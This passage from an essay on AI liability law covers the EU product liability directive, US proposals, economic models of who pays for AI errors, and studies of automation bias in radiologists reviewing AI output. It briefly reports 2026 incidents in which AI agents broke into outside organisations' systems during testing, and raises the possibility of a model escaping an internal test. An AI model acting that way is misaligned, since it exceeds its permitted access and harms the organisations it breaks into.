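Courts will have to decide how safe an AI needs to be. The directive lists circumstances they must consider, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning. Under the directive, a better product on the market doesn't alone make an older one defective. The directive doesn't specify whether courts should compare a screening AI with an average radiologist, an excellent one or another AI. If courts choose the average radiologist, an AI that outperforms one could keep missing tumours while its developer pays almost nothing. But courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. The directive's example is a smoke alarm, and a patient could argue that cancer screening software is similar.

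Some of its provisions concern human review. A label saying that software is suitable only for use with a radiologist can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes the behaviour of users who lose concentration. If the AI was defective and the radiologist carelessly missed its error, her carelessness doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient, though the developer may be able to recover part of the money from her or her clinic under national law. The developer therefore has some reason to find out whether reviewers in practice catch the errors they are supposed to catch.

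Victims also get help with evidence, which matters because few could explain how a neural network went wrong. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant documents, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the developer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect was likely. The developer can contest all these presumptions.

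A developer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence seems unlikely to help with ordinary AI errors, because they are well known. A developer also usually can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from software updates under the developer's control.

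The list of losses is short:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Lost money with no injury or damage behind it |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Discrimination and breaches of privacy, by themselves |
| Damage to private or mixed-use property | Property used only for work |
| Loss of private data | Data used for work |

Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. A patient with a missed tumour could sue the developer, but an investor misled by an AI-assisted audit could not, nor could a business whose lawyer relied on faulty legal software. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is likewise liable without fault for harm to people but not for financial losses, and JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

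Most deployers are also outside the directive, because it covers products and not services. A clinic counts as a manufacturer if it builds a screening system for its own use, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service, but not if it buys one and uses it as intended. At the margin, this favours buying AI over building it. A clinic that buys is still governed by national medical negligence law, and strict liability affects it only through the developer's price and terms.

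### National laws on the eve of the deadline

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. Germany's Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October, only two months before the deadline (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from the governing coalition, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirms that the bill passed that week. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) explains that the new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

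Austria appears certain to miss the date. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, wrote on 4 December that consultation on the draft had closed on 12 November but the government had not sent a bill to parliament. If Austria misses the date, an Austrian injured by defective software would have to use the existing law, because a person generally can't rely on an EU directive directly against a private company. Courts must interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows. The victim might also have a claim against the Austrian state for its delay.

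### The argument over a wider European rule

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The directive would have helped victims who sued for negligence by giving them access to evidence and by letting courts presume in some cases that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. It would not have made deployers strictly liable.

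Calls to revive the withdrawn proposal for AI liability rules grew after a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during testing. The parties that support the Commission's president split over the question in a parliamentary debate on 22 October (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main regulation on AI, already gives Europe a full set of rules. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin the week before (Jahangir 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

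The product liability directive leaves the gap that the Socialists and Greens describe. In one of the incidents, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because Hugging Face is a business, it could not claim for any losses under the directive. A developer also has a defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, so the directive may not cover a model that escapes during an internal test. The AI Act allows regulators to fine developers, but the fines don't compensate victims.

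This debate is mostly about developers of powerful models. A new act would affect a clinic deciding whether to keep its radiologist only if it extended to deployers or changed what developers charge.

### The American debate in autumn 2026

American politicians of both parties spoke in favour of liability for AI in autumn 2026, but meant different things by it. The Trump administration wants to rely on existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, consider existing liability laws more effective than new rules. On 9 October the president's AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents at once and remedy the harm.

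Existing law relies mostly on negligence and product liability. Even product liability is often less strict than it sounds, because American courts commonly judge a product's design by whether a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Legal experts told Eastland that these laws may not be strong enough, and that few precedents establish how careful developers have to be or who pays for what an agent does. A firm deciding today whether to let an agent work unreviewed therefore can't estimate its liability with much confidence.

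Senate negotiators spent September discussing a "duty of care" for AI developers. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the plan would involve the federal courts. Days later, Reuters (2026) added in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof of "reasonable steps" to prevent harm. Both terms come from negligence law, though here an official could check the precautions in advance. Stan (2026) notes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Most American accident law is state law, so an override that reached lawsuits for damages could leave some victims with less protection than they have now.

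Other proposals would make it easier to hold AI companies liable:

- Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to make both the developers and the operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House.
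- In the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported the plan on 7 October.

The Hawley–Murphy bill is more relevant to the choice between people and AI, because the operators it covers include firms that only use an agent. But it concerns hacking, and hospitals usually worry more about wrong doses.

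The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for full strict liability, with courts treating training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. His proposal would conflict with the requirement that the activity be uncommon, unless courts considered how few companies train such systems rather than how many people use them.

As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal statute that makes a careful deployer pay for its AI's mistakes. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) reports that the bills they are preparing address company liability, among other subjects.

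### When the law requires a person to sign

Some laws keep people in the work by reserving certain acts for licensed people or firms, without making anyone pay for harm. American federal rules require a qualified physician to interpret every mammogram, so a clinic could not use AI alone to clear normal scans, however accurate the software and whatever the liability rule. State laws require a licensed engineer to seal the plans for many buildings. Only a licensed lawyer may represent someone else in court, and a company listed on an American stock exchange needs an audit report from a registered accounting firm.

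A rule of this kind directly restricts which modes of work a firm can use. In the beam example, a sign-off requirement rules out AI alone, so the practice must choose between reviewed AI and an engineer working alone. On a job where an error would do $1,000 of harm, the required review costs $18 and prevents $5 of expected harm. If the AI's error rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, review would no longer be worth its cost even on a job where an error would do $10,000 of harm. A strictly liable practice would then drop the review if it could, but the sign-off rule would still make it pay for one.

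Sign-off rules also produce the kind of step that Gao and Huang attribute to strict liability. The responsible reviewer they picture at risk 4 is much like an engineer with a seal. If many activities in that category require a licence, people could stay involved long after the AI becomes accurate enough for a strictly liable firm to use it alone.

The signature doesn't guarantee a useful review, though. American licensing boards forbid engineers to seal work they haven't supervised, but a board can't easily tell a careful reading from a quick one. A practice that needed a seal and faced no other liability would choose the cheapest review the board accepted, such as the $6 quick look, even on jobs where strict liability would lead it to pay for the full review.

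## Who pays, and what happens when AI and people face different rules

The beam example assumed that the engineering practice pays for every harmful error, whether an engineer or the AI made it, but the law often treats the two kinds of error differently. In Europe, developers will be liable for defective software even if they were careful, while a careful doctor or engineer usually owes nothing. This difference can change which mode of work is cheapest for a firm and can keep people in jobs that an AI would do more safely.

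### A stricter rule for the AI

Suppose the practice must pay for all of the AI's errors, including those that get past a reviewer, but owes nothing for the errors of a careful engineer working alone. The engineer's calculation then costs the practice $60 however great the harm, while reviewed AI still costs $20 + 0.005H. The engineer becomes the cheapest choice once

H > $40 / 0.005 = $8,000,

instead of $13,333. Review still starts to pay at $3,600, because that threshold compares two modes that both use the AI.

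Now suppose the AI improves until it errs in 0.1% of cases. Reviewed AI costs $20 + 0.0005H, and the engineer takes over at

H > $40 / 0.0005 = $80,000.

If the practice paid for everyone's errors, it would no longer use an engineer alone for any job. Under the unequal rule, an engineer alone remains the cheapest choice for the most dangerous jobs as long as the AI makes any errors. Even if the AI's error rate were 0.01%, the practice would use her alone when an error would cause more than $800,000 in harm, which is a small loss for a building collapse.

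| | AI alone | Reviewed AI | Engineer, cost to the practice | Engineer, cost including harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI errs in 1% of cases, harm of $10,000 | $102 | $70 | **$60** | $80 |
| AI errs in 0.1% of cases, harm of $100,000 | $102 | $70 | **$60** | $260 |

In the second row, the AI alone is cheaper to run than the engineer and makes half as many harmful errors. Reviewed AI makes a quarter as many. The practice still chooses the engineer because that saves it $10 a calculation, even though the total cost, including harm, is $190 higher.

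Gao and Huang claim that strict liability keeps people in high-risk work, and this case fits their claim better than any other. But people keep the work here because their errors cost the firm nothing, and they would keep it even if they made more errors than the AI.

### Drivers and carmakers

Cars are the main example in the economic literature on unequal rules. De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, model drivers who can either drive themselves or buy a fully autonomous car. A driver who buys one no longer has to take care on the road, and the manufacturer may be liable for accidents instead of the driver.

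A driver's reasons for buying an autonomous car depend on what driving himself would cost him. Suppose careful driving costs him €300 a year in effort and still causes €200 of expected harm to pedestrians. An autonomous car costs its maker €220 a year in software updates and monitoring, and causes €100 of expected harm. Leaving aside the cost of building either car, switching saves €180 a year (€500 minus €320). The next table shows how much of that saving the driver and the maker would take into account.

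| Rule for drivers | Rule for the maker | Most the driver would pay | Maker's cost | Gain from a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strict liability | €500 | €320 | €180 |
| Negligence | Negligence | €300 | €220 | €80 |
| Negligence | Strict liability | €300 | €320 | None |
| Strict liability | Negligence | €500 | €220 | €280 |

The gain from selling an autonomous car equals the true saving only when drivers and the maker are both strictly liable. If drivers face negligence and the maker faces strict liability, nobody buys the autonomous car, even though it is safer. De Chiara and colleagues note that American law on drivers and defective products resembles this combination, and find that it discourages adoption even more than negligence for both. The opposite combination, with strict liability for drivers and negligence for the maker, encourages too much adoption. A worse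 autonomous car, with €350 in upkeep and €250 of harm, would still sell, even though driving by hand costs €100 less in total.

The rules also affect research, because a maker under strict liability saves the damages it would have paid for each accident it prevents. Under negligence, it already avoids damages by taking due care, so fewer accidents bring it no direct gain. Courts may also demand more care once better technology makes care cheaper, which reduces the maker's saving. In the model, negligence therefore always leads to too little research. Strict liability for both sides leads to the right amount, except when better technology would bring in a new group of buyers. The maker would then have to lower its price for everyone, so it may not invest enough.

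Changing what counts as negligence could also correct the mismatch. Suppose courts found a driver negligent for driving at all when an autonomous car would have been the better choice. He would then count the €200 of expected harm and would again be willing to pay €500. In the beam example, an engineer's calculation on the $100,000 job would cost the practice $260 instead of $60, so the practice would switch to reviewed AI, which would cost $70. But a court would again need to know the error rates and costs of both options.

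The model assumes that pedestrians can do nothing to prevent accidents. If pedestrians can prevent some accidents, strict liability may make them less careful, so the paper suggests using strict liability while the technology is developing and switching to negligence once it is mature. This reason for switching hardly applies to patients.

A second assumption is that one company sells all the autonomous cars. Langlais and Li (2024), in *Which Liability Laws for Artificial Intelligence?*, also study a monopoly, but their robots sometimes need a human driver. The maker may be liable when the robot drives itself, and the user when the user drives. Every combination of strict liability and negligence leads both maker and user to take the right amount of care if courts set the standards correctly. But no combination is best for all three of sales, research and overall welfare. Strict liability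 on both sides is therefore a less certain remedy than it appears in the model of fully autonomous cars, at least where one developer dominates the market.

More generally, Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni recommend strict liability when the injurer can adopt a technology that reduces harm, and negligence when the victim can, because whoever bears the remaining harm gains from reducing it. A clinic can replace a less accurate reading method and a patient can't, so this favours strict liability for the clinic. But the clinic must be strictly liable for errors made with the old method too. If it pays only for errors made with the new one, it gains nothing when the new method prevents an accident.

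They add that a negligence standard should depend mainly on the safety achieved rather than the money or effort spent. If a court looks at how many hours an engineer spent on a design, an engineering practice whose AI reaches the same level of safety in a tenth of the time could look careless. The practice can adopt the AI and keep the saving if the court asks instead whether harmful errors stay below one in 500. That test requires reliable error rates, which a small practice might not have for its own jobs.

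### How the developer's liability reaches the deployer

If the law makes the developer pay damages, the deployer bears the cost only through the price or the contract. In a competitive market, the developer must charge enough to cover its expected damages. Whether this affects how the deployer gets the work done depends on what the charge is for.

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, compares two ways for a carmaker to recover its liability costs. Suppose another 1,000 miles a year would cause 0.015 more accidents, each costing the maker $25,000 in damages. The maker could charge a mileage fee of $375 for those miles, and the owner would travel them only if they were worth at least that much to him. Or it could predict his mileage and add the expected damages to the purchase price. Once he had bought the car, he would travel the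 extra miles even if they were worth only $100 to him. Buyers would pay for this overuse in the purchase price, so Shavell expects competitive makers to charge by the mile.

The same choice arises with software. Suppose the developer now pays for all the AI's errors, while the engineering practice pays for its engineers' errors. The AI errs in 1% of cases, and the harm from an error, H, is again spread evenly across the practice's jobs from $0 to $20,000. If the developer adds exactly the expected damages to the price of each calculation, the practice pays $2 + 0.01H for unreviewed AI and $20 + 0.005H for reviewed AI, including the engineer's time. These costs are the same as when the practice was liable for the AI's errors, so the thresholds stay at $3,600 and $13,333.

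To set that price, however, the developer needs to know how much harm an error on each beam would do, whether an engineer reviewed the calculation, and how many errors she catches. Simpler prices give quite different results:

| How the developer charges for its liability | What the practice does |
|---|---|
| Expected damages for each job and mode | AI alone up to $3,600, reviewed AI up to $13,333, then the engineer |
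| $100 on every calculation | Engineer for every job |
| An annual fee | AI alone for every job, if it buys the software |

The $100 charge is the average expected damage across all the jobs if nobody reviews them. It makes the AI cost $102 even for a garden shed, while the engineer costs between $60 and $100 including the harm from her own errors, so the practice doesn't use the AI at all. If the developer charges an annual fee instead, the practice can then run each calculation for $2 without considering the harm. Neither charge gives the practice a reason to pay for a review, because a review doesn't reduce what it pays the developer.

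When the deployer is liable, nobody has to work out such a price. The practice knows whether a beam is above a school or a shed, so it can decide job by job. But it usually knows less than the developer about how the AI fails, and can do little to improve it. Guerra and colleagues argue that this favours making the manufacturer pay when neither the operator nor the victim was careless. The manufacturer can pass the cost on to operators through fees, but operators have no comparable way to pass incentives back to the manufacturer.

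Their argument works even if buyers can't judge safety. Suppose one robot costs $50,000 to make and will cause $30,000 of harm without anyone's negligence, while a safer one costs $60,000 to make and will cause $10,000. If manufacturers pay for this harm, competition sets the prices at $80,000 and $70,000. Buyers choose the safer robot because it is cheaper. If nobody has to pay for the harm, the more dangerous robot is $10,000 cheaper, and careful operators have no financial reason to avoid it.

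This result depends on competition and on the manufacturer still being in business. A robot bought years ago may remain in use after newer ones have become much safer. Guerra and colleagues suggest that liable manufacturers would respond with free upgrades, expiry dates or leases, but a manufacturer that has closed cannot do any of these. A developer can withdraw an old version of an AI that runs on its own servers more easily than a manufacturer can withdraw a machine from a customer's workshop.

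A monopolist might not pass any of its liability costs on to buyers. In the car example, a driver under a negligence rule will pay at most €300 a year, so a monopolist charges €300 whether its cost is €220 or €290. The higher liability reduces its profit but not the driver's willingness to switch. Once its cost exceeds €300, it stops selling to him. A developer's liability can therefore rise over a wide range with no visible effect on adoption, and then remove the AI option completely.

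A contract can also require the deployer to reimburse any damages the developer pays, or commit the developer to covering the deployer's losses. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, give the example of Microsoft, which in 2023 promised to protect paying customers against copyright claims over what its AI produced. They suggest that such a promise can encourage customers to use the software and give Microsoft a stronger reason to avoid infringement. A developer that charges by the job and also makes its customers pay the damages would need to lower its price or lose them to a competitor.

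Shavell concludes that when two autonomous cars collide, holding each maker strictly liable to the other car's owner doesn't make the roads safer than having no liability. Suppose each owner loses $25,000 in a collision. Without liability, each bears his own loss. Under strict liability, each is compensated for his own loss but pays fees that cover $25,000 of damages to the other. Either way, each takes account of only half of the $50,000 total. Shavell proposes that makers pay the damages to the state instead, so that each owner bears his own loss and, through the fees, the loss to the other.

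This result doesn't carry over to most high-risk work, where only one side suffers harm, such as a clinic's patients or the people under an engineer's balcony. A strictly liable firm already pays for all of that harm. Payments to the state would also give both sides a reason to hide accidents. Shavell thinks this would be manageable for cars that record their movements electronically, but warns that it could be a serious problem elsewhere.

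### When developer liability slows adoption

Making the developer pay can lead to better AI but fewer users. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) illustrate this in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* with an AI that handles some situations itself and hands the rest to its user. With a better AI, the user has to step in less often but is less attentive when she does.

| System | Chance that the user must step in | User's effort each time | Expected harm each time | Cost of developing the system | Total expected cost |
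|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100% | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Less autonomous AI | 60% | 40 | 20 | 5 | 41 |
| More autonomous AI | 20% | 40 | 30 | 25 | 39 |

The more autonomous AI is best for society if everyone uses it. But a quarter of users don't realise that they can make harmful mistakes through inattention. These users value the AI only for the effort it saves them, so they will pay at most 16 for the less autonomous system and 32 for the more autonomous one.

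The developer has a monopoly. If it doesn't have to pay for any harm, it prefers to sell the less autonomous system to everyone. Strict liability makes the more autonomous system more profitable, as long as the developer keeps the price low enough for everyone to buy it. However, users who recognise the risk will now pay extra to escape their own liability, so the developer can earn more by raising the price and selling only to them.

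| Developer's liability | System | Price | Who buys | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Less autonomous | 14 | Everyone | **9** |
| None | More autonomous | 32 | Everyone | 7 |
| All harm | Less autonomous | 16 | Everyone | −1 |
| All harm | More autonomous | 32 | Everyone | 1 |
| All harm | More autonomous | 42 | Only users aware of the risk | 2 |
| All harm | Less autonomous | 26 | Only users aware of the risk | **5.5** |

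The first row uses a price of 14 instead of the published example's 16, because users who recognise the risk and must pay for the harm themselves would refuse to pay 16. The developer's preference is the same at either price. The published example also omits the last row, which is the most profitable choice under strict liability. With these numbers, strict liability leads to the less autonomous system, shuts out a quarter of the users and raises the total expected cost from 41 to 44.5.

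The result could reverse with other numbers. In the general model, developer liability can encourage investment in better AI, but it can also raise the price or stop the developer from selling. Obidzinski and Oytana assume that harm happens only when the user steps in, so the model leaves out errors the AI makes by itself. It fits a pilot taking over from an autopilot better than an AI clearing scans alone.

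They also consider users who understand the risk and can, with effort, be more attentive. In that version, it is best for the developer to pay nothing, because buyers already reward it for reducing harm and being liable makes users more attentive.

A similar trade-off applies to professionals who check an AI's answers. De Chiara and colleagues model a professional who can pay for a check that reveals some of a generative AI's unreliable answers. If she pays for the harm, she has the right incentive to check. But she can't see how much the developer invested in accuracy, so only the developer's liability gives it a reason to invest. They conclude that making the professional pay is worthwhile only if it leads her to check. As AI becomes accurate enough to use without checks, the case for making the developer pay gets stronger.

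In the beam example, review can fall sharply if the developer pays for every error and charges the same price with or without review. The practice then gains from a review only by protecting its reputation. If each review costs $18 and reviewing stops one harmful error in every 200 calculations, the practice comes out ahead only if an error would cost it more than $3,600 in lost reputation and business.

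Developer liability can also reduce the use of AI. A professional with a reputation to protect may expect that she won't bother to check the AI's output if the developer pays for any harm. She may then avoid the AI, although she would have used and checked it if she were liable herself.

The law could make the developer pay only if the professional had checked. This would preserve her reason to check, but a court would have to find out whether she did.

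### Doctors who use AI as an adviser

A doctor's liability may depend on her decision and on whether she followed the AI's advice. Dai and Singh (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence on Call*, model a doctor choosing between a standard treatment and an unusual one, such as a higher dose of a cancer drug. Under the rule they regard as current practice, she is safe from liability if she chooses the standard treatment. If she chooses the unusual one and it harms the patient, the AI's advice can count as evidence for or against her.

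The doctor earns a net fee of €40 for using the AI, so she may use it even when she has already made up her mind. Suppose she is 95% sure that the unusual treatment is right and will prescribe it whatever the AI recommends. If she is wrong and the patient is harmed, her liability is €2,000 higher if the AI advised against the treatment and €2,000 lower if it supported it.

| AI's accuracy | Expected extra liability from using the AI | Does she use it? |
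|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% × (60% − 40%) × €2,000 = €20 | Yes |
| 90% | 5% × (90% − 10%) × €2,000 = €80 | No |

A more accurate AI is more likely to contradict her when she is wrong, so using it exposes her to more liability. If she were 99% sure, the extra liability from the more accurate AI would be only €16, and she would use it. She therefore uses the AI when she hardly needs it and may avoid it when she is less certain, which is when it would help patients most.

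Dai and Singh also consider a rule under which the AI's recommendation becomes the standard of care. A doctor who uses the AI would then be liable for harm only if she departed from its advice. This can encourage her to use the AI in difficult cases, but it can also increase unnecessary use, and neither rule is better for every patient. The incentive to use AI in easy cases comes partly from the fee, so the pattern should be weaker where hospitals pay doctors a fixed salary.

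Liability can therefore affect adoption in different ways, even within one hospital. It could lead a doctor to buy AI advice and then ignore it, to follow AI advice she doubts, or not to use the AI at all.

### The person who takes the blame

In the mismatch example, an error that the reviewer misses still counts as the AI's. A court might instead treat it as the engineer's, because she approved the calculation. If she took due care, the practice would then owe nothing. The thresholds would be the same as under a negligence rule that treats only unreviewed AI as careless, so the practice would start reviewing at $1,800 and never use an engineer alone.

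When an error would cause $3,000 of harm and the AI errs in 1% of cases, the $18 review prevents only $15 of expected harm but saves the practice $30 of expected liability. Half of that saving comes from preventing errors, and half comes from changing who counts as responsible for the errors the review misses. A reviewer who caught nothing would save the practice the same $30 if a court believed she had been careful.

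The developer may have an even stronger interest in a human reviewer. In Dai and Singh's account, the developer is liable when an autonomous medical AI makes the final decision, and the doctor is liable when the AI only assists her. A developer that expects to pay €40 a scan in liability for an autonomous product can therefore avoid the cost by selling the same software as an assistant. It might do so even if the software were accurate enough to work alone, and the clinic would still need a radiologist. The European directive limits this strategy, because a developer can't excuse a defective product by requiring human review.

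The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, she argues, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it, even when they had little control over what happened. The legal scholar Charlotte Tschider similarly describes people in the loop as "liability shields" for the companies that develop AI.

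Accidents with partly automated cars show how this can happen. After a driver died in 2016 while using Tesla's Autopilot, the company said the system "still requires the driver to stay alert". Obidzinski and Oytana also describe a 2019 crash in California in which a driver using an automated driving system hit another vehicle and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver. Both drivers had a duty to watch the road, so blaming them wasn't necessarily wrong. But people find it hard to stay alert when a system rarely needs them, and the manufacturer knows this when it designs the system.

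Criminal blame and financial liability can fall on different parties. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Uber had meanwhile settled with members of the victim's family, so the driver's presence did not spare the company from paying.

Companies also have a reason to collect evidence against operators. Under the rule Guerra and colleagues propose, the manufacturer doesn't pay if it can show that the operator was negligent, so it would design its robots to record what the operator does. Guerra and colleagues count this as an advantage, because operators who expect to be found out will take more care. The record could also be one-sided, with every ignored warning saved but little to show whether anyone could have responded to so many.

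An employee's signature does not help a firm that is strictly liable for all errors, though under negligence it can help the firm prove due care. An outside professional can protect the firm further if the victim can claim from the professional instead.

A well-informed professional would charge for that protection. Suppose an error in a beam would cause $10,000 of harm, the AI errs in 1% of cases, and an outside engineer catches half of the errors. If she expected to pay for all the errors she missed, she would charge $68 a review, $18 for her time and $50 for her expected liability. Reviewed AI would then cost the practice $70, the same as when the practice itself was strictly liable. If she didn't know the AI's error rate and charged only $18, the practice would pay $20 and have a financial reason not to tell her the rate.

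## How much harm human review prevents

In the beam example, an $18 review is worth paying for once an error would do $3,600 of harm, assuming the engineer catches half of the AI's harmful errors. If she caught 10% of the errors, the threshold would be $18,000, and if she caught none, no amount of harm would justify the review. Most of the evidence on what reviewers catch comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

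### What reviewers do when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated them (Sánchez, 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*). The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

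| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Harm at which an $18 review would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | $9,091 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | $7,258 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | $3,956 |

The last column shows the beam example with the catch rate set to the share of wrong suggestions that the radiologists corrected. In that example, reviewed AI is never the cheapest mode when reviewers catch less than about 25% of errors, so a firm with reviewers like those in the first two groups would never choose it. A very experienced reviewer prevents 2.3 times as much harm per review as an inexperienced one, so a strictly liable firm should be willing to pay her up to 2.3 times as much.

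These catch rates may not hold in real clinics. Nearly a third of the AI's suggestions in the main test were wrong, far more than with real products, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Radiologists might be more careful with real patients, or less alert when errors are rare. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, so some of the mistakes might have happened anyway.

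Sánchez describes a smaller experiment that did include this comparison. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without AI but only 39% with it. In the beam example, review would start to pay at about $2,500 if reviewers caught 71% of the AI's errors, and at about $4,600 if they caught 39%.

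A clinic could try to avoid this loss by having the radiologist record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) lists this among the ways institutions keep people engaged. But she would have to read the whole scan herself, so the AI would save her less time.

False alarms can mislead reviewers too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

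Training might help, but it doesn't fully protect reviewers from wrong advice. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. In one group, half the cases came with deliberately wrong advice from a language model, and that group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered advice. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show how much the course helped. In another experiment, physicians did about equally badly whether they thought the same wrong advice came from an AI or from a human expert. A firm that replaced its AI with a junior colleague might therefore find review about as difficult.

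### Trials with and without people

To measure what a reviewer adds, a trial must compare AI plus human review with AI alone, and few trials do. A 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, comes closest. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some using only their usual reference materials and others also using GPT-4.

| Who worked on the cases | Median score |
|---|---|
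| Physicians without GPT-4 | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

The two-point difference between the groups of physicians could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the result shows that a much better adviser doesn't necessarily make its users much better. The physicians could consult the AI however they liked and gave their own answers, so the trial doesn't directly measure how well they would have reviewed a finished answer from the AI.

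AI has helped more in breast screening. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI. Sánchez suggests that people work better with AI when its output is easy to check, though nobody has tested this explanation directly. A radiologist can look at the region the AI marked, whereas checking a diagnosis may take as much thought as making one.

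The Swedish trial compared reviewed AI with people but had no AI-alone group, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed. Other researchers have tested AI alone, with no reviewed group. In a trial with 900 diabetes patients, a system that looks for eye disease without a specialist detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients. To calculate a catch rate, a clinic would need results with and without review from the same system and similar patients.

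Three-way trials seem to be even rarer outside medicine. A meta-analysis of experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Singh and colleagues, found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone, especially when the AI is the better one.

Reviewers also can't correct errors that never reach them. Many American hospitals used a system that alerted doctors to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of the cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who looks for sepsis only after an alert will catch none of the cases the system misses, however carefully she examines the patients it flags.

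### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also use good advice badly because they don't realise how much of it they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who makes an estimate, then sees an AI's estimate based partly on the same evidence, and treats the two as independent. If a doctor and an AI both rely on the same X-ray, for example, the doctor will find their agreement more convincing than she should.

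Suppose an engineer estimates the load on a beam from ten equally useful pieces of evidence, plus general knowledge that is as useful as ten more pieces. The AI has the same general knowledge, and half of its other evidence is also in the engineer's ten pieces. The table shows the average squared error of each estimate, with the engineer's error without AI set at 100.

| Pieces of evidence the AI uses | AI alone | Engineer with AI, double-counting | Engineer with AI, combining correctly |
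|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 89 | **86** |
| 12 | 91 | 86 | **82** |
| 16 | 77 | 80 | **75** |
| 20 | **67** | 75 | **67** |

The AI helps the engineer in every row. But once it uses more than about 14 pieces of evidence, the AI alone is more accurate than an engineer who double-counts. If g, e and a are the amounts of evidence in the general knowledge, the engineer's observations and the AI's, and λ is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has, her error is

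1/T + 2λa/T², where T = g + e + a.

The AI's error is 1/(g + a). The second term in the engineer's error is the penalty for the overlap, and it would be zero if the AI used only evidence that she lacked.

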